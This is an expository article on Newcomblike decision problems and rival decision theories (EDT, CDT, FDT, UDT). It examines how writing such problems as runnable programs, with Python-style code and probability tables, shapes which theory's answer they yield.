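# Decision problems as programs: runnable specifications for testing theories of rational choice

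## Newcomblike problems, decision theories and the parts of a runnable specification

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she does not know everything that affects the outcome. A decision problem consists of the acts open to her, the states the world might be in, the outcome of each act in each state, and the utility of each outcome, which is a number representing how much she values it. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

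Nobody disputes how to apply this rule to a bet on a coin. People disagree about how to apply it to Newcomblike problems, in which an act is evidence about something it does not cause, such as an earlier prediction or the choice made by a copy of the agent. Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* suggests voting as the most realistic example, since a large electorate probably contains people who reason much as the voter does.

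Philosophers have mostly argued about these problems as short prose stories, but some researchers now write them as code. An executable specification states a decision problem in a form that a computer can run or use to work out what a given theory recommends. Such a program needs definite values and functions, so its author has to make modelling choices about matters the story left open.

### Three problems

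The physicist William Newcomb devised the first problem and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a 99% accuracy record has already predicted her choice, put the million in the opaque box if and only if the prediction was one-boxing, and left.

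Taking both boxes brings in $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever the opaque box holds. A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, strengthens this argument by adding a friend who has looked inside the opaque box and signals which choice is better. She will signal "both" whatever she saw, so the agent might as well take both boxes without looking at her signal. The argument for taking only the opaque box is that nearly all one-boxers have left with $1 million and nearly all two-boxers with $1,000.

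The twin prisoner's dilemma replaces the predictor with a second person. Two people who know they reason in the same way sit in separate rooms, and each chooses to cooperate or defect. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets the payoffs at $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. These are Newcomb's payoffs with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are essentially the same.

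In the smoking lesion problem, smoking itself is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of its carriers a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent must decide whether to smoke, and she cannot find out whether she has the lesion. She values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000.

In all three problems, the agent's act directly controls only a small, sure gain, while the large prize depends on something that the act is correlated with but does not cause. The correlation comes from a model of the agent in one problem, a mind like hers in another, and a bodily condition in the third. The theories disagree about which of these sources should count in the agent's choice.

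### Four theories

All four theories maximise expected utility. They differ in which probabilities they use to evaluate an act the agent has not yet performed. Below, *a* is an act, *o* is an outcome and U(*o*) is the utility of that outcome.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected value conditional on the agent's performing it:

EDT: choose the *a* that maximises Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*)

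Here P(*o* | *a*) is ordinary conditional probability, P(*o* and *a*) divided by P(*a*). It is the probability an outsider would assign to *o* on learning that the agent had done *a*. It is undefined when P(*a*) is zero. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that this is the normal case for a deterministic agent with a perfect description of herself, because every act but one has probability zero.

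Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value:

CDT: choose the *a* that maximises Σ P(*o* | do(*a*)) · U(*o*)

The expression do(*a*) means an intervention that sets the act from outside the model and cuts the influences that normally determine it. Some causal theorists use other formulations. Lewis, for example, averaged over hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend on her acts. The versions agree on standard cases, including Newcomb's problem.

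Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, moves the intervention up a level. The agent treats her choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would be best, wherever that function is at work. With F for that output:

FDT: choose the *a* that maximises Σ P(*o* | do(F = *a*)) · U(*o*)

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and her predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, yet nobody can coherently imagine one correctly showing 7336 while the other correctly shows something else. Similarly, when an FDT agent imagines making a different choice, she also imagines a different prediction. Applying the FDT formula requires a map of such logical connections, and this is the theory's weakest point. Yudkowsky and Soares say that how to discover the map from observation and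 experiment is perhaps their largest open problem. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, add that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would find out what she needs to know.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. Dai pictured the world as a program that calls the agent's own code as a subroutine, so that choosing an output means choosing it at every place where the world makes that call. The later form of the theory selects a policy, a rule π that assigns an act (or a probability for each act) to every possible observation, and rates policies by the beliefs the agent had before she observed anything:

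UDT: choose the π that maximises Σ P(*o* | π) · U(*o*), then do what π prescribes

In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister (2011) describes two forms of the theory, one in which the agent picks the best output for the input it has received and another in which it picks the whole mapping from inputs to outputs in advance. In an example from LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers her $10 or $20, but pays nothing if her answer differs from the one she would have given on the other face. An agent who optimises each answer separately can end up saying $10 because she expects that she would have said $10 on the other face, whereas an agent who chooses a whole policy says $20 on both faces.

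The three problems above contain no informative observation, so choosing a policy there amounts to choosing an act. The distinction matters when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second one only for agents who would leave the thousand on seeing it full. EDT and CDT agents treat the observed contents as given and take both boxes. FDT and UDT agents follow the policy that makes a full box likely, so they leave the thousand.

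| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | cooperate | refrain |
| CDT | two boxes | defect | smoke |
| FDT | one box | cooperate | smoke |
| UDT | one box | cooperate | depends on the reading |

The last column is less settled than the others. Some defenders of EDT argue that an agent who already feels the urge to smoke learns nothing more about her arteries by giving in to it. On this "tickle defence", an EDT agent smokes, but the same reasoning has her take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. UDT's answer depends on how the probabilities are computed, which Dai left to an unspecified "mathematical intuition". The UDT agent smokes if that intuition follows logical dependence, the reading MacDermott and colleagues prefer, but seems to refrain if it simply conditions on the policy.

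### Graphs, programs and trees

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. In the smoking lesion problem, arrows run from the lesion to smoking and to cancer, and from both smoking and cancer to utility. No arrow joins smoking to cancer. An intervention on smoking removes the arrow from the lesion to smoking and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged.

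Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, turns such a graph into a list of assignments, one per variable, each with its own source of randomness. With numbers filled in, the list becomes a probabilistic program, that is, a program that makes random choices and can be conditioned on observations:

```
lesion  = flip(0.1)
smoke   = flip(0.9 if lesion else 0.2)
cancer  = flip(0.99 if lesion else 0.01)
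utility = 1000 * smoke + 1000000 * (1 - cancer)
```

The call flip(0.1) returns true, or 1, one time in ten. In 10,000 typical runs, the agent has the lesion in 1,000 and smokes in 900 of those. The agent also smokes in 1,800 of the other 9,000. To condition on smoking, we keep only the 2,700 runs in which the agent smokes, and a third of those have the lesion. To intervene, we replace the second line with `smoke = 1` and run everything again. The agent then smokes in every run, but the share with the lesion is still a tenth. An EDT agent uses the probability of one third, while a CDT agent uses one tenth.

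The cancer rates and the payoffs come from the story. The numbers in the first two lines are invented, because the story contains no figures for how common the lesion is or how strongly it promotes smoking. The EDT agent's choice depends on these invented numbers. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, derived the condition for a close variant with a parasite in place of the lesion. In that variant, an EDT agent takes the pleasant act only if the ratio of the pleasure to the harm exceeds the rise in the probability of harm that comes with the act. Here the ratio is one in a thousand, and in the program above smoking goes with a rise of about 31 percentage points, so the EDT agent refrains. She would smoke if the lesion were set to barely affect smoking. Changing these numbers does not change what the CDT agent does.

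A game tree shows the order in which chance events and choices can occur. In Newcomb's problem, the tree begins with a fork where the predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. Each branch leads to a second fork, where the agent takes one box or two, and the four tips carry the payoffs. The agent cannot see into the opaque box, so she cannot tell which of the two later forks she has reached. Points that an agent cannot tell apart form an information set, and she must choose the same way at all of them. If the box is transparent, the set splits in two and she can plan for each case. In the absent-minded driver problem, both points in the information set lie on a single path. The driver comes to two identical intersections and wants to turn at the second, but cannot tell which one he has reached.

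A decision tree represents the order of events and what the agent knows at each choice well, but it has no natural place for the predictor's accuracy. If the first fork is a chance event with a fixed probability, that probability cannot depend on a later choice, so the author has to specify the connection separately.

### What a runnable specification contains

A runnable specification of a Newcomblike problem has four parts: the world, the agent's procedure, the link between the agent and her predictor or copy, and the score. Many disagreements about what a program has shown concern just one of these parts.

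The world covers the acts, the chance events, the order of events and the payoffs. Even these are harder to specify than the stories suggest. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) needs thirteen conditions to specify Newcomb's problem, and notes that other authors seldom state some of them. For instance, the agent must have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because earlier thinking might influence the prediction. She must also have no reason to care about later rounds, or she could one-box to build a reputation.

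The agent's procedure takes in a description of the problem and returns an act or a policy. Sjölander separates the theory the agent follows from the agent's model of the situation, which may be wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately give their agents accurate models, because a chess player who thinks she is playing checkers reveals little about her skill at deciding. The procedure can also change the problem itself. If a call to a decision theory replaces the second line of the smoking program, every agent runs the same calculation, with or without the lesion, and the correlation that made the problem interesting disappears. To keep the correlation, the program must let the lesion affect the agent in some other way, perhaps through her tastes.

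The link, which ties the prediction or the copy's choice to the agent, is the part that prose descriptions most often omit. Dai's first example in code omitted it too, leaving the predictor's work to a function with the comment "not shown here". Some authors have the predictor run the agent's own policy. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), the predictor applies a formula to the probability that the agent one-boxes. Saying that the predictor is "99% accurate" does not fully specify the link either, because a programmer still has to choose how to read the phrase. Neal takes it to mean that the predictor is right equally often about one-boxers and two-boxers. The philosopher Isaac Levi read such phrases as claims about all predictions together. If 99 people in 100 one-box, a predictor who always guesses "one box" meets Levi's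 standard without any skill, and is wrong about every two-boxer. Neal's reading is the natural one, since it alone makes the agent's act evidence about the prediction.

The score is the number that the program reports as success. Sjölander complains that authors often call one theory better than another without defining what it means for a theory to perform well. In the smoking program, one possible score compares the average utility of those who happened to smoke with that of those who did not. The smokers get about $664,000 and the others about $977,000. Another score compares the average when everyone must smoke, $893,000, with the average when everyone must refrain, $892,000. The lesion and the payoffs are the same in both cases, but the first score favours the EDT agent's choice and the second favours the CDT agent's. There is a separate dispute about which scores and which problems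 are fair to the competing theories.

A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Algorithmic formalization of FDT* calls the standard problems "almost always grossly underspecified" and regrets that no specification language exists for them. One could conclude that the field mainly lacks a good notation. A critic quoted in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* would expect little from one, because they hold that decision theories concern which decisions are sensible and have no bearing on how to program an AI.

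Two works from the summer of 2026 replace the vague story in Newcomb's problem with a definite mechanism, yet they favor different decision theories. *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) writes the problem as a short program in which predictor and agent run the same policy, and finds that FDT becomes the obvious theory. Neal describes how a predictor could work from statistical patterns in people's histories, concludes that one should take both boxes, and credits CDT with that answer. For a near-perfect predictor who simulates the agent's thoughts, Neal recommends taking one box and again credits CDT. So it is an open question whether writing down the four parts settles a dispute between decision theories or only records the author's answer to it.

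## The view that writing the problem as a program dissolves the dispute

The most direct case for thinking that a program can settle the matter comes from *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search*, an essay of June 2026. The essay treats an entire decision problem as one function, Env, which takes a policy as its input and returns a utility. The right policy is whichever one makes the output largest:

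Policy* = argmax Env(Policy)

Here argmax means "the input that gives the highest value". If the world contains chance events, Env returns an expected utility. A solver needs only a few lines of code to list the candidate policies, run Env on each and keep the one with the highest value.

The formula contains no do() and no conditional probability, so any connection between the agent and the rest of the world has to appear inside Env as ordinary code. This is attractive because FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares stated it, requires a specification of logical connections that nobody knows how to write. In a program, that specification is a list of the places where the code calls the policy.

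### One policy, two calls

In condensed form, the essay's twin prisoner's dilemma looks like this, with C for cooperating and D for defecting:

```
payoff = {("C","C"): 10, ("C","D"): -20, ("D","C"): 20, ("D","D"): -5}

def twin_dilemma(policy):
    me   = policy()
    twin = policy()
    return payoff[me, twin]
```

The function calls the policy once for the agent's move and again for the twin's, because the twin reasons exactly as the agent does. It then looks up the agent's payoff. The essay allows two policies, "always cooperate" and "always defect". Their payoffs are 10 and −5, so the search selects "always cooperate".

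Neither policy can produce the payoffs of 20 or −20. The usual argument for defecting depends on both, since defecting yields 20 instead of 10 if the twin cooperates and −5 instead of −20 if the twin defects. A policy that flips a fresh coin at each call can produce them, but always cooperating is still best. If the policy cooperates with probability *p*, the two mismatched outcomes are equally likely and their payoffs cancel out, so the expected payoff is 10*p*² − 5(1 − *p*)², which is largest when *p* is 1.

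Newcomb's problem has the same shape:

```
def newcomb(policy):
    prediction = policy()
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == "one" else 0
    act = policy()
    return opaque if act == "one" else opaque + 1000
```

The predictor forecasts the agent's choice by running her policy, then either fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. The program then runs her policy again for her actual choice, and the last line pays her. A one-boxing policy returns $1,000,000 and a two-boxing policy returns $1,000. According to the essay, a perfect predictor and an identical twin are logically the same, and the two functions make it easy to see why.

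The essay then adds one line, to represent the problem that it thinks a causal decision theorist has in mind:

```
def newcomb_override(policy):
    prediction = policy()
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == "one" else 0
    act = policy()
    act = intervention()        # the added line
    return opaque if act == "one" else opaque + 1000
```

After the predictor has finished with the boxes, the added line replaces the policy's answer with an act from outside the program. There are now four possible results.

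| Policy | Intervention | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | $1,000,000 |
| one box | two boxes | $1,001,000 |
| two boxes | one box | $0 |
| two boxes | two boxes | $1,000 |

An intervention that takes both boxes pays $1,000 more than one that takes a single box, whatever the policy. The best combination is therefore a one-boxing policy with a two-boxing intervention. In the essay's example, an agent running on a computer is programmed to one-box. The predictor reads the program and puts $1 million in the opaque box. Then a cosmic ray flips a bit at the last moment, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

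The essay concludes that the dispute between CDT and FDT is about the environment. CDT is right if an agent can change her act at run time, while the program is running, in a way the predictor can't foresee. FDT is right if she can change only the policy, before the run begins, at what programmers would call compile time. On this view, knowing which of the two programs describes our situation would settle the dispute.

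### Why a causal theorist can accept the first program

A causal theorist can accept `newcomb` as a complete and accurate record of what happens and still take both boxes. She agrees that the prediction matches the act on every run, but she evaluates each act by what it would bring her given the contents of the box, which are already settled when she deliberates. In the code, this means she imagines a different result from the second call to `policy` and leaves the first call unchanged, while an FDT agent imagines a different result from both.

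The text of the program is the same either way, and the one-boxing answer comes from the decision to make `policy` the input and search over inputs. Both calls read that one input, so the search never considers an act that departs from the prediction. The two sides disagree about whether to consider such an act. Someone else could write the same story as a function of the act alone, with the contents of the opaque box as an unknown constant. Maximising over that function's input always gives two-boxing.

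A defender of the essay could reasonably reply that if the agent is a deterministic program and the predictor runs it, the second call must return the same output as the first. The agent therefore shouldn't guide herself by a possibility that no run could realise. But the same objection applies to FDT, since an agent whose code outputs "two" cannot make both calls return "one" either. Under both theories, a deterministic program has to consider doing something it won't do.

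The search avoids this difficulty by running Env on many policies, but that puts us in the position of a designer choosing which policy to install. A designer who follows CDT would also install a one-boxer, as long as the predictor examines the agent afterwards, because the installation would cause the prediction. The program therefore settles a question on which the theories already agree. The critic quoted in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* relies on this distinction between the designer's choice and the agent's when denying that decision theories tell us how to program an AI. A commenter there calls the denial tendentious, a way of winning by definition. That seems fair, but the same objection applies to choosing Env's input so that both calls must agree.

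The essay concedes that CDT would be correct if true interventions were possible. This would answer the objection if two-boxers expected something like the cosmic ray to happen. If *q* is the agent's probability that her act is an intervention that the predictor missed, and the prediction is otherwise certain to match, then one-boxing is better by 999,000 − 1,000,000*q* dollars in expectation. She should therefore take both boxes only if *q* exceeds 99.9%. Causal theorists don't defend two-boxing by claiming to be that sure the predictor missed their act. Neal, for example, requires only that participants be free to reconsider in the ordinary sense, which he says need not imply indeterminism.

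The idea that the dispute is really about interventions is much older than the essay. In 1994, Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* that much of the debate was misplaced. They thought the disputes depended on the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings the event about. They took no stand on whether an agent should regard her own act as an intervention. Hitchcock extended their proposal in 2016 in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*.

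But CDT can do without interventions. Schwarz's *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* raises three problems for the proposal and suggests that fixing them leads back to roughly the theory that David Lewis and Brian Skyrms held in the early 1980s. Nothing in that older theory corresponds to the added line in `newcomb_override`. Suppose the agent gives probability *c* to the opaque box being full. One-boxing is worth *c* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth that plus $1,000. She uses the same *c* in both sums because her act has no effect on the contents, even if she is certain that the prediction will turn out to be correct. The essay therefore concedes something only to people who think of an intervention as an event in the world, and many two-boxers don't.

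### Two games in one story

Wolpert and Benford had already tried to dissolve the problem in a similar way in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), using probability distributions instead of programs. Benford had worked with Newcomb, who said he would take only the opaque box because there was no point in fighting a godlike being.

Let *y* be the agent's act and *g* the predictor's guess. There are two ways to break up their joint probability, and Wolpert and Benford give each to an imaginary player:

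Fearful: P(*y*, *g*) = P(*g* | *y*) · P(*y*)

Realist: P(*y*, *g*) = P(*y*) · P(*g*)

In Fearful's game, the predictor controls P(*g* | *y*), the probability of a guess given the agent's act, and the agent controls P(*y*). If the predictor is accurate, the agent should take one box. In Realist's game, the predictor controls P(*g*) and the agent sets P(*y*) independently of the guess, so she should take both boxes. Each game has a single correct answer, and the paradox comes from treating them as one game.

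Wolpert and Benford also prove that nobody can play both games at once. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time about either act, and the agent takes both boxes with probability 3/4. She then takes both boxes about 96% of the time when the prediction is "two", but only 25% of the time when it is "one". Realist's game requires her act to be independent of the prediction, and here it is not. The same conflict occurs at every accuracy above one half, unless the agent is certain to perform one particular act. Wolpert and Benford therefore call perfect prediction a red herring and conclude that Newcomb's question is "not properly posed". The longer version of the paper, *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009), calls a game "over-played" if the players' permitted strategies can contradict each other, so that they are not as independent as the description assumes.

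Neal replies that Realist's game omits the problem's defining feature, which is that the predictor has some skill. A two-boxer believes only that her act doesn't cause the prediction, and she doesn't have to believe that the two are statistically independent. This objection looks right, and the essay faces it too. In both cases the analyst has rewritten a method of evaluating acts as a belief about the world.

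Wolpert and Benford's treatment of time is a further sign that their analysis leaves something out. They count it as an advantage that the analysis does not involve time, so it would apply equally well if the "predictor" watched the agent choose and filled the boxes afterwards. But a causal theorist would take two boxes in the original problem and one in the reversed problem, because there taking one box would cause the million to be there.

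### Where the concrete analyses part

Neal insists on definite mechanisms as firmly as the essay does. He defends CDT by starting from a case where almost everyone accepts the causal answer and changing one feature at a time.

Neal starts with the smoking lesion problem, in which the lesion gives people a desire to smoke and the agreed answer is to smoke. He then supposes that everyone wants to smoke equally and knows the same facts, and that the lesion affects which decision rule people follow. The tickle defence no longer works, since people can't detect the lesion by noticing an urge to smoke. Neal would still smoke. He also supposes that a person could pay a small sum to find out whether she has the lesion. An EDT agent would apparently pay and then smoke whatever the result, which Neal considers clearly irrational.

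The third case is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes one prediction for a whole population. Participants learn, say, that the share of one-boxers in Toronto is either 80% or 20%, but they don't know which. If it is 80%, every participant's opaque box contains the million, and if it is 20%, none does. A participant who sees herself as a typical Torontonian, and who starts with even odds, will be 80% confident that the majority chooses as she does, whichever choice she makes. Under EDT, she should therefore take one box. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers.

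The last step is the standard problem, with a predictor who sorts people into categories by traits such as education, height or brain volume and knows how often people in each category take one box. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people are in a category where 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in a category where 55% do. By sometimes guessing at random, the predictor can be right 77% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. EDT favours taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, so 77% is more than enough. The participant must not know how the predictor treats her own category, because then she would learn nothing new about the box from her choice.

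Neal recommends taking both boxes here. He argues that if the participant knew every cause linking her choice to the predictor's data, she would take both boxes whatever those causes were, so she should do the same when she doesn't know them. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, had already rejected this kind of step. Her act is evidence of what is in the box only until she learns the causes. Ahmed holds that choosing with and without that information are different problems, and that assuming the difference doesn't matter begs the question against EDT.

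If we give the category predictor to the essay's program search, the line that sets the prediction looks up a table of past frequencies and doesn't call `policy`. Two-boxing returns $1,000 more than one-boxing, so the search gives Neal's answer. An author could avoid this result by deciding that the earlier people whose choices the table records were also running the agent's policy. Changing the policy would then change the table, and one-boxing would win. Neal considers whether an FDT agent would reason like this and calls it a "rather extravagant hypothetical". The programming language doesn't determine who counts as running the agent's policy, so the author has to decide.

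The two approaches also agree at the other extreme. Neal argues that predicting a person almost perfectly would require simulating her thoughts, and that on a functionalist view of the mind the simulation would be conscious. A participant therefore can't tell while deliberating whether she is the person or the simulation. If she is the person, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box puts $1,000,000 in the box. With even odds, the causal advantage of taking one box is ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000, or $499,500. The person and the simulation both face this choice, so the total advantage is $999,000, which equals the difference between the two outputs of `newcomb`.

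The match also holds in a harder case. Neal supposes that the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority, and that all four versions of the participant take one box with probability *p*, each randomising separately. An outsider who maximises the real participant's expected winnings gets *p* = 0.99983, which is worth eight cents more than always taking one box. A participant who reasons causally, giving herself a one-in-four chance of being the real person, gets the same *p*. The answers agree because a small change in the policy slightly changes the behaviour at every call, and the total effect is the sum of the separate causal effects.

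The disagreement concerns the case in between, where the predictor runs an accurate simulation and the agent knows she isn't the simulation. If a simulation could be accurate without being conscious, Neal would treat it like prediction from categories and take both boxes, though he doesn't argue for that. He also notes that CDT would recommend both boxes to someone who, if she were the simulation, wouldn't care what the real participant received. He finds such indifference bizarre. The essay's program contains `prediction = policy()` in all of these cases, and its answer is always one box.

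| How the predictor works | Maximising Env(Policy) | Neal's causal analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Past frequencies for the agent's category | two boxes | two boxes |
| Conscious simulation that cares about the real participant | one box | one box |
| Conscious simulation that doesn't care | one box | two boxes |
| Accurate simulation without consciousness | one box | two boxes |

For Neal, the answer depends on whether the thing running the policy has experiences and on what it wants, and the program leaves out both. He admits it is hard to say whether any simulation is too faithful to be mere categorising but too crude to be conscious. If there are such simulations, FDT has a distinct role in some cases.

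Neal also stipulates that the participants are human, which matters because the essay's code most literally describes the case of an AI participant. He remarks that a predictor could easily copy an AI and run it in the same artificial surroundings, which would give a perfect prediction. But he leaves open whether this would create one conscious being or two, and whether the right choice for an AI is the same as for a human.

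The prisoner's dilemma follows the same pattern. Neal's players, Alice and Sue, are embezzlers who know little about each other's reasoning. Each can leave a $1,000,000 payment to her partner in place, or cancel it and take $1,000 for herself. When such people are paired at random from a single population, the defectors end up $1,000 richer on average, and Neal recommends defecting. A faithful program would call one policy for Alice and another for Sue, and a search over Alice's policies would also choose defection. The essay's twins cooperate because the program calls the same policy for both.

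### Choosing a whole policy at once

The policies in `newcomb` take no input. Once a policy can respond to observations, it matters which version of FDT the essay has defined. In the simpler version, the agent asks what her decision function should output for the observation she has actually made. But Env takes the entire function as input, including its outputs for observations she never makes.

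That makes the theory coincide with UDT. Both now choose from the same set of options, the complete policies. Both weigh outcomes by the chance events in the program as they stood at the start, without conditioning on anything the agent later observes. UDT's formula adds up P(*o* | π) · U(*o*) over all outcomes, and that sum is simply the expected utility that Env returns for the policy π. The theories could still have differed over how outcomes depend on the policy, but the program settles that for both of them. (The essay confuses matters slightly by using "updateless" for a policy that ignores its observations, which is not what the word means in UDT.)

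*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* discusses a case called Bomb. An agent sees a live bomb in the Left box, and taking the Right box costs a small fee. A predictor put the bomb there only if he expected her to choose Right on seeing it, and he errs once in a trillion trillion times. An agent whose policy is to choose Left even on seeing the bomb almost never encounters one and never pays the fee, so the search selects that policy unless she values her life at more than a trillion trillion times the fee. FDT therefore tells an agent who is looking at the bomb to take Left. This is terrible advice to someone in front of the boxes but sensible to someone writing the agent's code in advance, which is the only point of view that Env(Policy) contains.

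The essay considers one case in which FDT seems to do badly. Two players each name a number below ten. If the numbers add up to less than ten, each player receives the number she named, and if they add up to more, both get nothing. An opponent who knows that the FDT agent predicts perfectly can name 8, confident that the agent will foresee this and settle for 1. Settling for 1 is best only if a total of exactly ten pays nothing. The essay doesn't say what happens in that case, but a program would have to specify it. The essay argues that the harm comes from the opponent's knowing the agent's policy, not from predicting well, and that the remedy is a larger set of policies that includes commitments and randomising.

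Under the Env formula, which policy wins depends on the code for the opponent, and somebody has to write that code before the search can start. Suppose the opponent reads the agent's policy and makes the best response to it. "Name 8 whatever happens" then earns 8, because the opponent can do no better than 1. Adapting to whatever the opponent names earns only 1, so the search would reject that policy. But if the opponent always names 8, adapting is the best the agent can do. If the opponent runs a search of her own, her code and the agent's policy depend on each other. The essay acknowledges that two programs simulating each other may never finish. As a way out, it suggests randomised policies or "reflective oracles", hypothetical devices that can answer questions about programs that themselves consult the device.

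## The view that one shared description should feed every decision theory

Writing Newcomb's problem as `newcomb(policy)` makes the prediction and the act depend on a single input, which builds part of a decision theory into the problem. Some programmers have tried to avoid this by writing each problem down once and giving the same description to EDT, CDT and sometimes FDT, so that any difference in the answers has to come from the theories.

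### The request for an "FDTbot"

The questioner in *Algorithmic formalization of FDT* was puzzled that people ask one another what FDT would recommend and get conflicting answers. Nobody asks a human what a chess program would do in a given position, because anyone can run the program. The questioner wanted an "FDTbot" that could be run on a decision problem, much as algebra software solves an unambiguous expression that a user types in. A participant in *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?*, a later thread on the same forum, asked for nearly the same tool, in which a user would enter a problem such as the smoking lesion, select a theory, and get the answer.

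One respondent to the first request named the size of the search as an obstacle, besides underspecified problems and the lack of a specification language. An agent who observes six yes-or-no facts (six bits) can receive 2^6 = 64 inputs. A deterministic policy assigns one of two acts to each input, so there are 2^64 policies, or about 18 quintillion. A computer that tried a billion every second would need about 585 years to test them all. The respondent could not think of an FDT problem with more than three binary inputs that anyone had answered correctly.

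That number applies to a program that uses no information about the problem's structure. If the payoff after one observation never depends on what the agent would have done after another, the program can choose the best act for each of the 64 inputs separately. Predictors break this separation, but usually in a simple way. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor needs to know only how the agent would respond to a full box. The standard problems also involve very few observations, so the size of the search can't have kept an FDTbot from handling them. Another respondent's explanation seems better: somebody has to draw the causal graph that FDT works on before the program can start, and in real situations drawing it may be most of the work.

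### One table and two formulas

The simplest shared description is a table of probabilities. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, extended CDT and EDT to agents who act more than once, and Leike and Everitt wrote a Python notebook that carries out the calculations. Each problem has a hidden state *s* that the agent can't observe, an act *a*, and a "percept" *e*, which is what the agent receives afterwards and which determines her utility. For a single choice, arrows run from the hidden state to the act and from both of them to the percept:

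P(*s*, *a*, *e*) = P(*s*) · P(*a* | *s*) · P(*e* | *s*, *a*)

In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is the content of the opaque box. Leike and Everitt use these numbers:

| Opaque box | Probability | Agent takes one box | Agent takes two boxes | Payoff for one box | Payoff for two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Empty | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.99 | $0 | $1,000 |

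Each theory is a few lines of code that take this table as input. Both average the payoffs over the two possible contents of the box. EDT weights the contents by P(*s* | *a*), their probability given the act, and CDT weights them by P(*s*), their probability before any act.

To evaluate one-boxing, the EDT function computes the probability that a one-boxer's opaque box is full. "Full and one box" has probability 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, and "empty and one box" has probability 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The box is therefore full 99% of the time, and one-boxing is worth $990,000. A two-boxer's box is full 1% of the time, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The CDT function uses a 0.5 probability that the box is full for both acts, and returns $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing.

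The paper's appendix gives that last figure as $500,500, but half of $1,000 plus half of $1,001,000 is $501,000. The mistake changes no recommendation, but doing the sum by computer would avoid this kind of error.

The same two functions handle the parasite problem that Altair proposed in place of the smoking lesion. Half of all agents have the parasite. Infected agents pet a kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2. Petting adds 1 to utility and the illness subtracts 10. Under EDT, petting has an expected utility of −7 and refraining −2, because the probability of infection is 80% given petting and 20% given refraining. Under CDT, the probability is 50% for either act, so petting has an expected utility of −4 and refraining −5.

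Anyone who accepts this table and this formula must agree that an EDT agent leaves the kitten alone. Someone who thinks that a sensible EDT agent would pet the kitten has to reject the table. The tickle defence replaces it with one that includes the urge the agent has already felt. The program can compute the consequences of either table, but it can't show which one describes the agent.

### How a second step splits evidential theory

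Under EDT, the agent conditions on her act. If she will choose again later, she could condition on the next act alone or on her whole policy, including what she would do in situations she may never reach. Writers discussing one-shot problems in prose did not need to distinguish these options, but anyone programming a two-step problem does, because they must specify what goes after the bar in P(*e* | …). Everitt and colleagues therefore define two theories, action-evidential and policy-evidential, and describe the difference as one between "what I do next" and "the kind of agent I am".

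CDT doesn't split into an act version and a policy version, because intervening on a later act cuts its connection to the hidden state. The act is then no evidence about anything that happens earlier. Everitt and colleagues prove that the next percept has the same probability whether the agent intervenes on her next act or on her entire remaining policy.

Their first example is Newcomb with looking. The agent may look into the opaque box at no cost before choosing, and whether she looks is unrelated to its contents. The notebook evaluates six policies:

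| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then always take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then always take two | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Look, take one box only if it is full | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| Look, take one box only if it is empty | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
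| Don't look, take two | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

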